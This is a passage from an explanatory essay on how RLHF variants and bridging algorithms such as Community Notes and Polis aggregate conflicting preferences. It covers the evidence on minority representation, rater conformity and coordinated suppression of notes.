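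The results for language models were mixed. When the researchers trained a small model on simulated preferences for ten colours, the worst-served group's favourite got only 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under DPO, the method that skips the reward model. But the win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. In a test where another AI model simulated groups who wanted different writing styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its proportional share, up from 38% under DPO, with almost no loss in win rate. For groups who wanted different levels of expertise, the share rose only from 13% to 14%.

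### Raising the worst-off group's score

Max-min training concentrates on whichever group the chatbot serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group and then maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − b × (distance from the starting model)

Developers can train a chatbot to serve the least satisfied group of annotators without knowing annotators' race or politics, which jury learning requires, but they do need to know which annotator made each comparison. They have to choose the number of groups in advance, with one reward model for each. The software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Each training step then adjusts the chatbot to raise the reward for the group whose average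 is currently lowest.

If training reaches its objective, no other chatbot could give the worst-off group a better result, after allowing for the distance penalty. The group's size makes no difference. Suppose each person in the colour example gets two points for their first choice, one for their second and none for their last. Ignoring the distance penalty, a chatbot with max-min training answers "red" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, so both groups average 1.33 points. It would do the same if there were 3,000 blue supporters and still only two red ones.

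These points are invented and can't be derived from comparisons alone. Adding ten to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change any of its predictions, but it can change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice affects which group gets priority.

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of annotators simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is less accurate than a coin toss.

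They then trained chatbots and measured how often each group's simulated members preferred the new answers to the original model's. The table shows the results for one pair of groups.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Max-min training did best for both groups, but comparing it with the first row exaggerates its advantage. The second row is a fairer comparison because the researchers tested their grouping method on equal numbers of annotators from each group. Across three pairs of groups, max-min training beat a single reward model with equal groups by about 1 to 8 percentage points. The software sorted every simulated annotator into the correct group, but real people may be harder to sort.

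In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. A short positive review could satisfy both groups, but when preferences directly conflict, max-min training has to make one group worse off to help another.

### Keeping the spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, preserves evidence of disagreement. In one version, the reward model gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

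P(a rater prefers x to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. Training fits both μ and σ to the raters' choices. Two answers can have the same average score, but a large spread suggests that people judge one of them very differently. The method needs no information about groups. It also guarantees nothing to any group, because the developer still has to decide what to do about the spread.

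The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question a rater had answered. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. The figure was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data but fell to 53% when they combined the two, so the method had detected the conflicting standards in the combined data.

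The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. Another version of the distributional method preferred it in 32% of cases when ranking answers by their average score, but only 13% when ranking them by the bottom 1% of their score distribution. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The tests covered only reward models, so a chatbot trained with them might behave differently.

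Ranking answers by their lowest ratings penalizes any answer that some people strongly dislike. This could help catch the coded threat, but it would also penalize the peaceful opinion. A cautious developer who used this rule would therefore miss less harm but restrict more harmless speech.

### The limits of a single score

A more detailed reward model isn't enough to avoid these problems, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other comes from forcing a single ranking onto people whose combined preferences don't form one.

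In one example, two thirds of people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A reward model that can't distinguish the first from the third has to give them the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. A more detailed model can distinguish all three but still can't fit the cycle. Each two-to-one majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it began.

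In experiments with simulated preferences and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, making the model's representation more detailed reduced the first kind of error and increased the second. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Extra detail doesn't necessarily make a reward model worse, because a perfectly trained model could ignore any detail that didn't help. The more reliable conclusion is that better language understanding can reveal a disagreement that a single score still can't express.

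### Tastes and harms

None of these rules distinguishes an unpopular answer from a harmful one. In the previous section, raters voted 64 to 36 for an answer that repeated the coded threat and 84 to 16 against a fair explanation of the peaceful opinion. The table applies four rules to those choices. For max-min training, the calculation assumes that the software has correctly separated the majority from the minority and that each group's scores for the two answers average zero.

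| Rule | Repeats the coded threat | Explains the peaceful opinion fairly |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with b = 0.1 | 99.7% | almost never |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | never |
| Random person or population-proportional | 64% | 16% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% |

The proportional rules and max-min training are much better than RLHF for people who hold the peaceful opinion. But under every rule, the model repeats the threat at least half the time. Sharing works for colours because a person who likes red is suited by red, and hearing "blue" at other times doesn't harm them. A rater's approval of a threat doesn't show that the threat is harmless to someone else. Repeating the threat less often reduces the harm, but the remaining threats are still unacceptable.

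If 10% of raters want answers that demean a minority, a perfectly proportional chatbot will demean that minority in 10% of its answers. Max-min training could give these raters even more influence if they were the least satisfied group. Bridging, which requires approval across groups, might exclude some of these answers, but it still relies on people's reactions.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first set limits that no preference can override. They want AI systems to pursue competence while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, systems could adapt to different languages, conventions and legitimate priorities. For example, a chatbot could help write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial, however many users wanted one. It could refuse requests that it couldn't satisfy within the limits.

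This order makes sense because the voting rule would choose only among answers that had already passed the floor. But the four proposed standards don't fully settle the running example. The coded threat may be illegal in one country and legal in another, so a developer might need an explicit rule against threats. Kazeev and Phan allow for extra safety limits on lawful but harmful answers. They also acknowledge that some governments require chatbots to endorse particular claims, so developers must either comply or leave the market. A floor based on law also can't protect peaceful opinions that the law suppresses.

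## How bridging algorithms score agreement across groups

Bridging algorithms reward approval from people who usually disagree with one another, so a large group has more trouble getting something approved alone than it would in a plain vote. The best-studied bridging system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which selects corrections to misleading posts. X publishes the system's code and ratings, so outsiders can examine the scoring.

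### Writing and rating notes

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note that corrects it or adds context. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and software uses their ratings to determine whether the note appears publicly below the post. AI accounts now write notes too, but the same human raters rate them, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

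At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Contributors tended to approve of notes by political allies and reject those by opponents, so the outcome depended partly on which side supplied more raters. An organised group could also improve a note's chances by coordinating to rate it helpful. Twitter wanted a score that separated a note's quality from its supporters' loyalty.

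### Splitting a rating into parts

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that Twitter chose. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that person *u* gives to note *n* as

predicted rating = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here m is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The rater's position on a single axis is f_u, and the note's is f_n. If a note is at +0.5, the product f_u × f_n adds 0.5 to the predicted rating from a rater at +1 and subtracts 0.5 for a rater at −1.

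The software works out people's positions on an axis from their ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. It places people close together if they judge the same notes alike. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a 13-country study that found this axis matched left–right politics, but they argue that one axis isn't enough.

Recommendation systems for films and shopping use much the same formula, but they select items with a high f_u × f_n, which means the item suits a particular person's tastes. Community Notes estimates this term to separate it from i_n, which it uses to score the note.

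To find all these values, the software starts with rough guesses and adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (m² + Σi_u² + Σi_n²) + 0.03 × (Σf_u² + Σf_n²)

The first part is an ordinary least-squares fit, which penalises big mistakes more than small ones. The other two parts penalise large values, so the software doesn't conclude much from a handful of ratings. (This leaves out how the code scales the sums.)

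The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, so when a note's support comes mostly from one side, the model usually attributes that support to shared views rather than to helpfulness. Twitter's researchers set the penalties this way because they considered publishing a bad note worse than failing to publish a good one.

### One example under two rules

The basic test for publication is that i_n must be at least 0.40 and the size of f_n, ignoring its sign, must be below 0.5. To see what this does, suppose that m is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero and sits at either +1 or −1, and there is no penalty. If a share *a* of the raters at +1 and a share *b* of those at −1 find a note helpful, the best fit satisfies

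0.2 + i_n + f_n = a

0.2 + i_n − f_n = b

Adding the equations gives i_n = (a + b)/2 − 0.2, and subtracting them gives f_n = (a − b)/2.

Suppose nine raters on one side all find Note X helpful and the only rater on the other side doesn't, while 75% of the raters on each side find Note Y helpful.

| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the first side | 100% (9 of 9) | 75% |
| Helpful ratings from the second side | 0% (0 of 1) | 75% |
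| Overall approval, if Note Y has equal numbers from each side | 90% | 75% |
| i_n | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Earlier rule (84% approval) | appears | stays hidden |
| Bridging | stays hidden | appears |

Note X's nine supporters have no more influence than its single opponent, because the fit depends on each side's approval rate, not its size. This is a big advantage for a minority if it forms one of the sides.

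But a note can pass the test without approval from most people on each side. If everyone on one side and 20% of the other find a note helpful, i_n and f_n are both 0.40, and the note passes. With these numbers, the rule requires average approval of at least 60% across the two sides and rejects notes that split them completely. Describing this as "agreement between people who usually disagree" therefore slightly overstates what the rule requires.

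### The penalty and the current rules

The penalty makes publication harder for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that, under X's current scaling, it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that provide no evidence of helpfulness. For a note with *k* real ratings,

i_n = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 9)

"Unexplained approval" is what remains of a rating after subtracting the rater's leniency, the effect of shared views and m. For Note Y it is 0.55. Note Y would score only 0.26 with eight ratings and would need 24 to reach 0.40. Note X would score even lower. With its ten ratings and a penalty on position one fifth as strong, i_n falls from 0.30 to about 0.15, while f_n rises slightly to 0.53.

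Andreou and Sirivianos describe X's scaling differently. In their version, the penalty amounts to only 0.15 of an extra rating, so even eight ratings would be plenty for Note Y. The two descriptions can't both be right, and the difference matters most for notes with few ratings.

The basic test still applies in X's core model, which the company refits every hour using about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. To be published, a note must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X also runs separate models for particular topics and groups. Since late 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them. All these models represent a person's viewpoint with a single number.

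Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found that only 59.2% of the notes X had published passed both parts of the basic test. Some of the others probably qualified through another model, and some may have failed because of errors in the reconstruction, which Laprevotte says reproduces X's model only moderately well. The basic test is therefore more useful for explaining the principle than for predicting whether X will publish a particular note. X also waits briefly before showing an approved note, and later ratings can reverse the decision until two weeks after the note was created.

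### Twitter's own tests

Before adopting the method, Twitter surveyed 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, while those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Compared with the other methods tested, bridging also raised perceived helpfulness by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

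The 41% figure may be too high, because Twitter used this survey to choose between several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison often benefits from chance. In a second survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. But that survey included notes that scored too low for publication, which could also explain the weaker result.

Nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes selected for bridging the parties helpful. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it than people who didn't. These surveys and experiments are good evidence that notes can change what people believe and share, but they tested corrections of misleading claims, and the selected raters didn't judge threats or insults.

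### After the switch from majority rule

Twitter replaced the 84% rule on 28 February 2022 and put a banner in the rating screen to explain the change. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Their main samples contained 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters before, and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters after. (The paper's total of 4,367 contributors counts people who were active in both periods twice.)

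The bridging model, fitted to both periods, placed raters in two distinct camps on the axis before the switch. Afterwards, the gap between the camps gradually became less pronounced, and the notes' positions changed in the same way. The change was smaller but still clear among people who had rated notes in both periods, so new raters can't account for all of it.

Bertani and colleagues also linked a rater to an author when the rater's judgments of that author's notes were clearly positive or clearly negative. They then measured how neatly these links divided contributors into two opposing camps, with a higher score meaning a neater division. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors had become more critical of one another's notes, but their criticism followed the division between camps less consistently.

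This change could make the ratings more useful as labels, because a rejection is better evidence about a note when it depends less on which side the rater is on. The change could also reflect contributors' incentives, since they must build up a record of ratings that match the eventual outcomes before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest that rejecting an obviously flawed note is an easy way to do this, because approving a note properly means checking its sources. Newcomers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since negative links rose even further, to 44.6%, when the researchers included only people who were already there before the switch.

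The study can't show that bridging caused any of these changes. Twitter expanded the programme at the same time, and the number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Russia had also launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch, which changed what people were arguing about. The results for returning raters make a change in who was rating a less likely explanation, but the same events could have affected those raters too.

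The bridging algorithm classified a smaller share of notes as helpful or unhelpful than the majority rule did, although its share grew over time. The rest stayed in a middle category, "needs more ratings". A platform that wants to correct as many posts as possible may find that requiring broader agreement leaves too many notes undecided.

To check quality, the researchers took 80 random notes from each period and asked ten outside evaluators to judge each one. They scored each note by subtracting the percentage of evaluators who found it unhelpful from the percentage who found it helpful. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, as the share of helpful verdicts went from about 58% to 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

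The researchers drew the notes at random, whether or not either rule would have published them, so they measured the quality of what contributors wrote. Even a significant result therefore wouldn't have shown that bridging selects better notes. A direct test would compare notes that only bridging would publish with notes that only the 84% rule would publish.

### Adoption by other platforms

According to Laprevotte, Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, while YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says the feature has fully launched only in the United States, where it replaced the company's outside fact-checkers. Meta has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries but won't publish notes there until it is confident the system works.

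On Meta's platforms, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, and a contributor's ratings count only after they have submitted ten ratings. A post's author who objects to a published note can ask for another review by different contributors. Laprevotte describes Meta's algorithm as closed-source, so outsiders can't check how closely its current scoring follows X's.

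### What happens without agreement

When raters disagree about a note, the note stays hidden and the post it addresses stays up. This default suits a system for adding corrections. Other uses of bridging also need a default for when raters disagree, and the choice determines whom the system protects.

Suppose the example community removes a post only when most members of each group disapprove of it. The peaceful opinion (post B) stays up because only 30% of the minority disapprove of it, but the coded threat (post A) also stays up because only 30% of the majority disapprove.

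Now suppose that everyone who doesn't disapprove of a post approves of it, and that the community shows a post widely only when most of each group approves. Only 10% of the majority approve of the peaceful opinion and only 10% of the minority approve of the threat, so few people see either post.

| What requires agreement from both groups | Post A, coded threat | Post B, peaceful opinion |
|---|---|---|
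| Removing a post | stays up | stays up |
| Showing a post widely | hidden | hidden |

A rule that treats the groups alike must treat these two posts alike, as the first section showed. Requiring the groups to agree before a post is removed protects people with unpopular opinions, but it leaves the minority exposed to threats that the majority doesn't recognise. If the groups must instead agree before a post is widely shown, the minority is protected from those threats, but the majority can block what the minority says to a wider audience.

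The outcome also depends on how strictly the system defines agreement. If people voted on removal using the simplified Community Notes formula, with m at 0.2, each post would get an i_n of (0.3 + 0.9)/2 − 0.2 = 0.40, and the size of f_n would be 0.3. That is just enough to remove both. If m were 0.25, both would stay up. The software estimates m as an average from all the votes, so votes on other posts could decide what happens to these two.

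Attaching a note is less drastic than removing or hiding a post, and it can give people information they lacked. A note that explains the code in post A might persuade some majority members who had missed the threat, whereas a vote on removal gives them no new reason to reconsider. But the threat would remain visible, and on Meta's platforms a note doesn't limit a post's reach. Meta keeps separate rules against harmful content and says that Community Notes doesn't replace moderation.

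### Ranking posts by approval from both sides

Social media feeds usually favour posts that attract clicks, comments and shares. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that increase understanding and trust between groups. One practical signal is what they call "diverse approval", the cross-group approval that Community Notes uses. People may approve of a post without sharing its conclusion, because they find it fair or worth reading.

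In principle, this gives a member of a minority a reason to present an unpopular opinion in a way that opponents can respect. It can also reward posts that avoid disagreement, and Ovadya and Thorburn warn that a feed might fill with cat videos. A more serious problem is that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a third group. A post expressing that prejudice would get approval from both sides, so Ovadya and Thorburn say a platform may need further limits on what bridging can promote.

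The best field evidence on such feeds comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five ranking methods over six months around the 2024 presidential election. The study enrolled 9,386 US adults and used a browser extension to change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers, except in a control group.

One method, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Two others promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those also demoted toxic posts. The remaining methods added news from credible sources or promoted posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

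On average across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Polarisation overall fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but very small. Only two methods produced a significant reduction individually: adding news, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. Diverse Approval did not, though with 1,433 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

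The new feeds didn't drive people away, which matters to companies that earn money from their attention. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on participants' well-being or empathy for the other party.

Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall more if platforms adopt such rankings themselves, because writers would then have a reason to change what they post. The same incentive could discourage people from posting opinions that most of the other side will never like. The experiment couldn't test this because it changed the participants' feeds but hardly changed the incentives for everyone else who posted. A study of minority speech would need to follow the writers and measure how many readers their posts lost.

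### Finding common ground with Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, uses bridging to summarise opinions. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then reduces the table to a map on which people with similar voting patterns are close together. It divides the participants into groups and shows how much support each statement has in each group.

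*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that a statement has "group-informed consensus" if people both inside and outside any given group are likely to approve of it. To measure this, Polis sorts people into distinct groups, whereas Community Notes places them along a continuous line. Someone running a Polis consultation can see which group objects to a statement, but the result depends on how the software divides people up.

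*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used two scores to look for shared views. One was the helpfulness value from the Community Notes model. The other was max-min agreement:

score = the lowest share of people who agree with the statement in any group

If people were voting on Notes X and Y, this score would be 0% for Note X and 75% for Note Y. The note that narrowly passed the Community Notes test with 100% and 20% approval would score 20%. Max-min agreement is therefore much closer than the Community Notes test to requiring consent from every group. A high score also gets harder to reach as the number of groups rises, because each new group can lower the score but never raise it.

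YourView, an Australian website that operated before the 2013 federal election, applied a similar idea to people. Participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible opponents counted for more. For each policy, the site reported both the plain percentage in favour and a percentage that gave more weight to the most credible participants, so readers could see whether the weighting changed the result.

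Governments and civic groups have used Polis in several countries, including for digital policy in Taiwan. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, also mentions its use in a British consultation on campaign data and in Austria's citizens' assembly on the climate. It describes how the calculation uses organisers' moderation decisions as well as votes, so organisers can influence which statements appear to unite people. Few publications have analysed the data from Polis conversations.

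vTaiwan, a public consultation project, used Polis to collect opinions on AI regulation and found five groups. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), its report listed the statements that divided people as well as those they agreed on, and organisers used both to guide a later discussion in person. An unpopular opinion could therefore fail to win consensus and still reach the people discussing the policy.

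## Where bridging loses minority support

Bridging protects a small group only if the software treats it as one of the sides that must agree. On Community Notes, the sides are roughly left and right, so a minority spread across both is outvoted within each.

### A second line of disagreement

Suppose one person in five distrusts official institutions, on the left and the right alike. If 90% of these people and 30% of everyone else rate a note helpful, its approval is 42% on both the left and the right. With m at 0.2, the simplified formula from the previous section scores the note at 0.42 − 0.2 = 0.22, well short of the 0.40 it needs. If the software had a second axis, with the distrustful at one end and everyone else at the other, it would count the two groups equally and the note would score (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − 0.2 = 0.40.

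Andreou and Sirivianos looked for such an axis by refitting X's core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, which X released in June 2026. An extra axis nearly always makes a model fit its own data better, so they held back 2% of the ratings and checked how well each version predicted them. They ran the full comparison on a smaller release from July. A second axis clearly improved the predictions, but a third hardly did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three.

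They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on it. Notes about immigration, which divides left and right more than any other topic they examined, lie close to its centre. To check that the axis didn't just reflect topic, they estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. The second axis improved those predictions more than the first did.

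The label for this axis is still a guess, because nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. The axis that predicted the COVID and Ukraine ratings may not be quite the same one, and region or language could also explain part of it.

Division on the second axis has a large effect on publication, even when left and right roughly agree on a note. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings and kept the fifth that divided raters least on politics. Among these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that were least divisive on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those most divisive on that axis.

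Andreou and Sirivianos do not conclude that X wrongly rejected the rest. The divisive notes got low helpfulness scores whether the model had one axis or two, so X's present rule would reject them even with a second axis. Some may in fact be less helpful. A note that most people reject but distrustful users rate highly may be a neglected correction or a conspiracy theory that includes a link.

The second axis raised the note's score in the example but didn't raise theirs, possibly because of where the model puts its neutral point. If the model places the large group close to the middle, at 0.25, and the distrustful group far out, at −1, the example note's score drops back to 0.22. An extra axis therefore protects a minority only if the model also gives the two ends similar weight. Even when it doesn't, the second axis still records who supports the note, which a one-axis model reduces to weak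 overall appeal.

A platform could use that record in opposite ways. It would publish fewer notes than now if it required agreement across both axes, and more if it accepted agreement across either. X has kept a single axis to avoid overfitting, which means learning patterns that are only noise. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which has four co-authors who work on Community Notes at X, gives another reason: extra axes might pick up writing style, tone or humour. The system would then require agreement between, for example, people who enjoy jokes and people who don't. The test on held-back ratings reasonably addresses the worry about overfitting, but not the worry that an axis might reflect style.

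### Small language communities

A minority's notes can also go unpublished because too few of its members rate notes. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten language communities by script and accented letters, which is a rough method. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of each community's notes that X would have published if they had received as many ratings as notes in general.

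| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| French | 295,419 | 34 | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

Only Greek and Hindi fall below the overall rate, and the adjustment closes the gap for Greek. So the rule doesn't seem to disadvantage most small languages once enough people have rated a note. But the adjustment may make the rule look better than it is, because publication attracts ratings. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings did worse than other notes with similar numbers of ratings, and those with more did better.

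The bigger problem for Greek speakers is that there are hardly any notes to publish. Greek-script notes make up 0.08% of the total, and a publication rate doesn't account for misleading posts that nobody annotated.

Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in these languages, and suggest that machine translation could let outsiders rate the notes too. They advise against lowering the threshold for small communities, where an organised group could most easily gather enough accounts. Where there are too few raters for bridging to work, they recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

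### Rewarding agreement

Even when enough people rate, they may not say what they think. In September 2022 Twitter began giving contributors a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Contributors can lose that ability if at least three of their five latest notes end up rated "not helpful". This is consensus-based auditing, which judges a rater's reliability by how often the rater agrees with the final outcome. Riot's accuracy scores for Tribunal reviewers worked on the same principle.

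The attraction is obvious, since a platform has to keep out careless and malicious raters somehow and usually has no answer key. But a rater who expects to be outvoted now has a reason to go along. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the choice as

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much people stick to their own opinion. They assume that it is lower for controversial notes.

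Suppose 90% of the minority and 30% of the majority find a note explaining the coded threat in post A helpful, and the two groups are the two sides of the axis. The note scores 0.40 and just passes. If minority raters expect the majority's 30% to prevail and ρ is 0.5, their average reported rating drops to 0.6. The score falls to (0.6 + 0.3)/2 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the note stays hidden. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that even with unlimited ratings, the software gets some notes' helpfulness wrong and places some mild dissenters in the majority camp.

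To see whether this happened, they rebuilt the model week by week from X's public data. The minority, meaning the smaller camp on the axis, fell from 41.6% of raters before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards, and those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well rater and note matched on the axis fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so which side people were on had become a worse guide to how they rated.

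New arrivals could have changed the overall shares, so Alimohammadi and colleagues also compared people who had joined before October with those who joined between October and January. The early users' minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% over the following months, while the newcomers' share barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. This fits the idea that people who knew the old rules were adapting to the new ones. With a later version of X's code, however, the early users' share fell by only 3 percentage points, rather than 6.6.

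This comparison is weaker than it looks because the newcomers faced the same scoring rule, leaving no control group. The model also estimates each rater's position relative to everyone else's, so a wave of new raters can shift the estimates for people whose behaviour hasn't changed. That autumn, Twitter also made notes visible to all its US users and relaxed its definition of "helpful", and Elon Musk bought the company.

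The model's average squared error on the current week's ratings more than doubled after the change, which fits poorly with the conformity explanation. If people had simply started copying the verdict they expected, the helpfulness score should have accounted for much of that, and ratings could have become easier to predict. People may have made different guesses about the verdict, as the researchers' own model allows, but noisier rating would also raise the error and weaken the correlation.

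Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes. The share of their activity that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, with no significant change in how much they rated overall. People protecting a score would be expected to do this, since it is easier to match the outcome on a note about a crypto scam than on one about an election. However, the definition of "controversial" is a bit odd, because it includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but not climate change.

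Conformity is a plausible cause of part of the shift, but we can't tell from the data how large a part.

### The same narrowing, read two ways

Bertani and colleagues, whose title credits the algorithm with decreasing polarisation, also found the two camps moving closer together. Their data run from the switch to bridging in February 2022 to about when Rating Impact began, so the two studies mostly cover different periods and could both be right. The dates weaken Bertani and colleagues' suggestion that people rejected more notes to earn the right to write their own, because contributors had that incentive for at most a few weeks of the period.

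A narrower gap looks the same in the ratings whether people have become fairer or more cautious. X could find out which by asking some contributors for ratings that don't affect their scores and comparing these with ordinary ratings of the same notes. If minority raters were much more critical when their scores weren't affected, their agreement in the ordinary ratings would be worth less as a training label than it appears.

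### Weighting raters by steadiness

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop judging raters by agreement. Their method fits the usual formula and then takes each person's residuals, the part of each rating that the formula doesn't predict. It gives the person a weight of

weight = 1 / (average squared residual)

and fits the formula again with these weights. If one rater's residuals are typically 0.1 and another's 0.4, the weights are 100 and 6.25, so the first counts 16 times as much. Someone who regularly rejects what the majority likes can keep a high weight, because the formula already expects this from their position on the axis.

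In a test on about a year of later ratings, the method lowered the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices of notes, though. A person who always rates along party lines may be very predictable, and this method could reward them for it.

The weighting is also affected by the lack of a second axis. For COVID notes, Andreou and Sirivianos's model had a typical error of 0.335 with one axis and 0.271 with two. A one-axis model treats the extra error as inconsistency, so people whose opinions depend on trust in institutions would be given less weight even if their opinions were consistent. Fitting a second axis before calculating the weights would be a sensible precaution.

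Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, if people rate honestly, their weights give the most precise helpfulness scores of any such weighting. They leave open whether the new rule would make people more honest.

### Suppression by a small group

Requiring broad agreement also lets people who want to prevent it block a note. Suppose 70% of raters on each side find a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.50. If a fifth of the raters on each side reject it regardless of its merits, approval falls to 56% and the score to 0.36. The note disappears, although most raters on both sides still support it.

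In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated raters, because nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are. They assigned a "true" helpfulness to each of 20,000 notes, generated 1.8 million ratings patterned on X's data, and ran X's open-source code on those ratings.

Even with honest raters, the software left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most of the conditions tested, and 30–40% in the most favourable one. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having few ratings per note rather than from bridging itself.

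Dishonest raters made things much worse. When about 20% of raters worked against helpful notes from one side, the software published almost none of those notes, while the other side's were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side, as few as 5% of raters acting dishonestly could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

X's software tries to filter out unreliable raters by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the notes' outcomes less than two thirds of the time. This is another example of consensus-based auditing, and in the simulations it worked only while dishonest raters were rare. When dishonest raters rejected helpful notes of every kind, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of all raters, because by then they had shifted the outcomes enough to look reliable.

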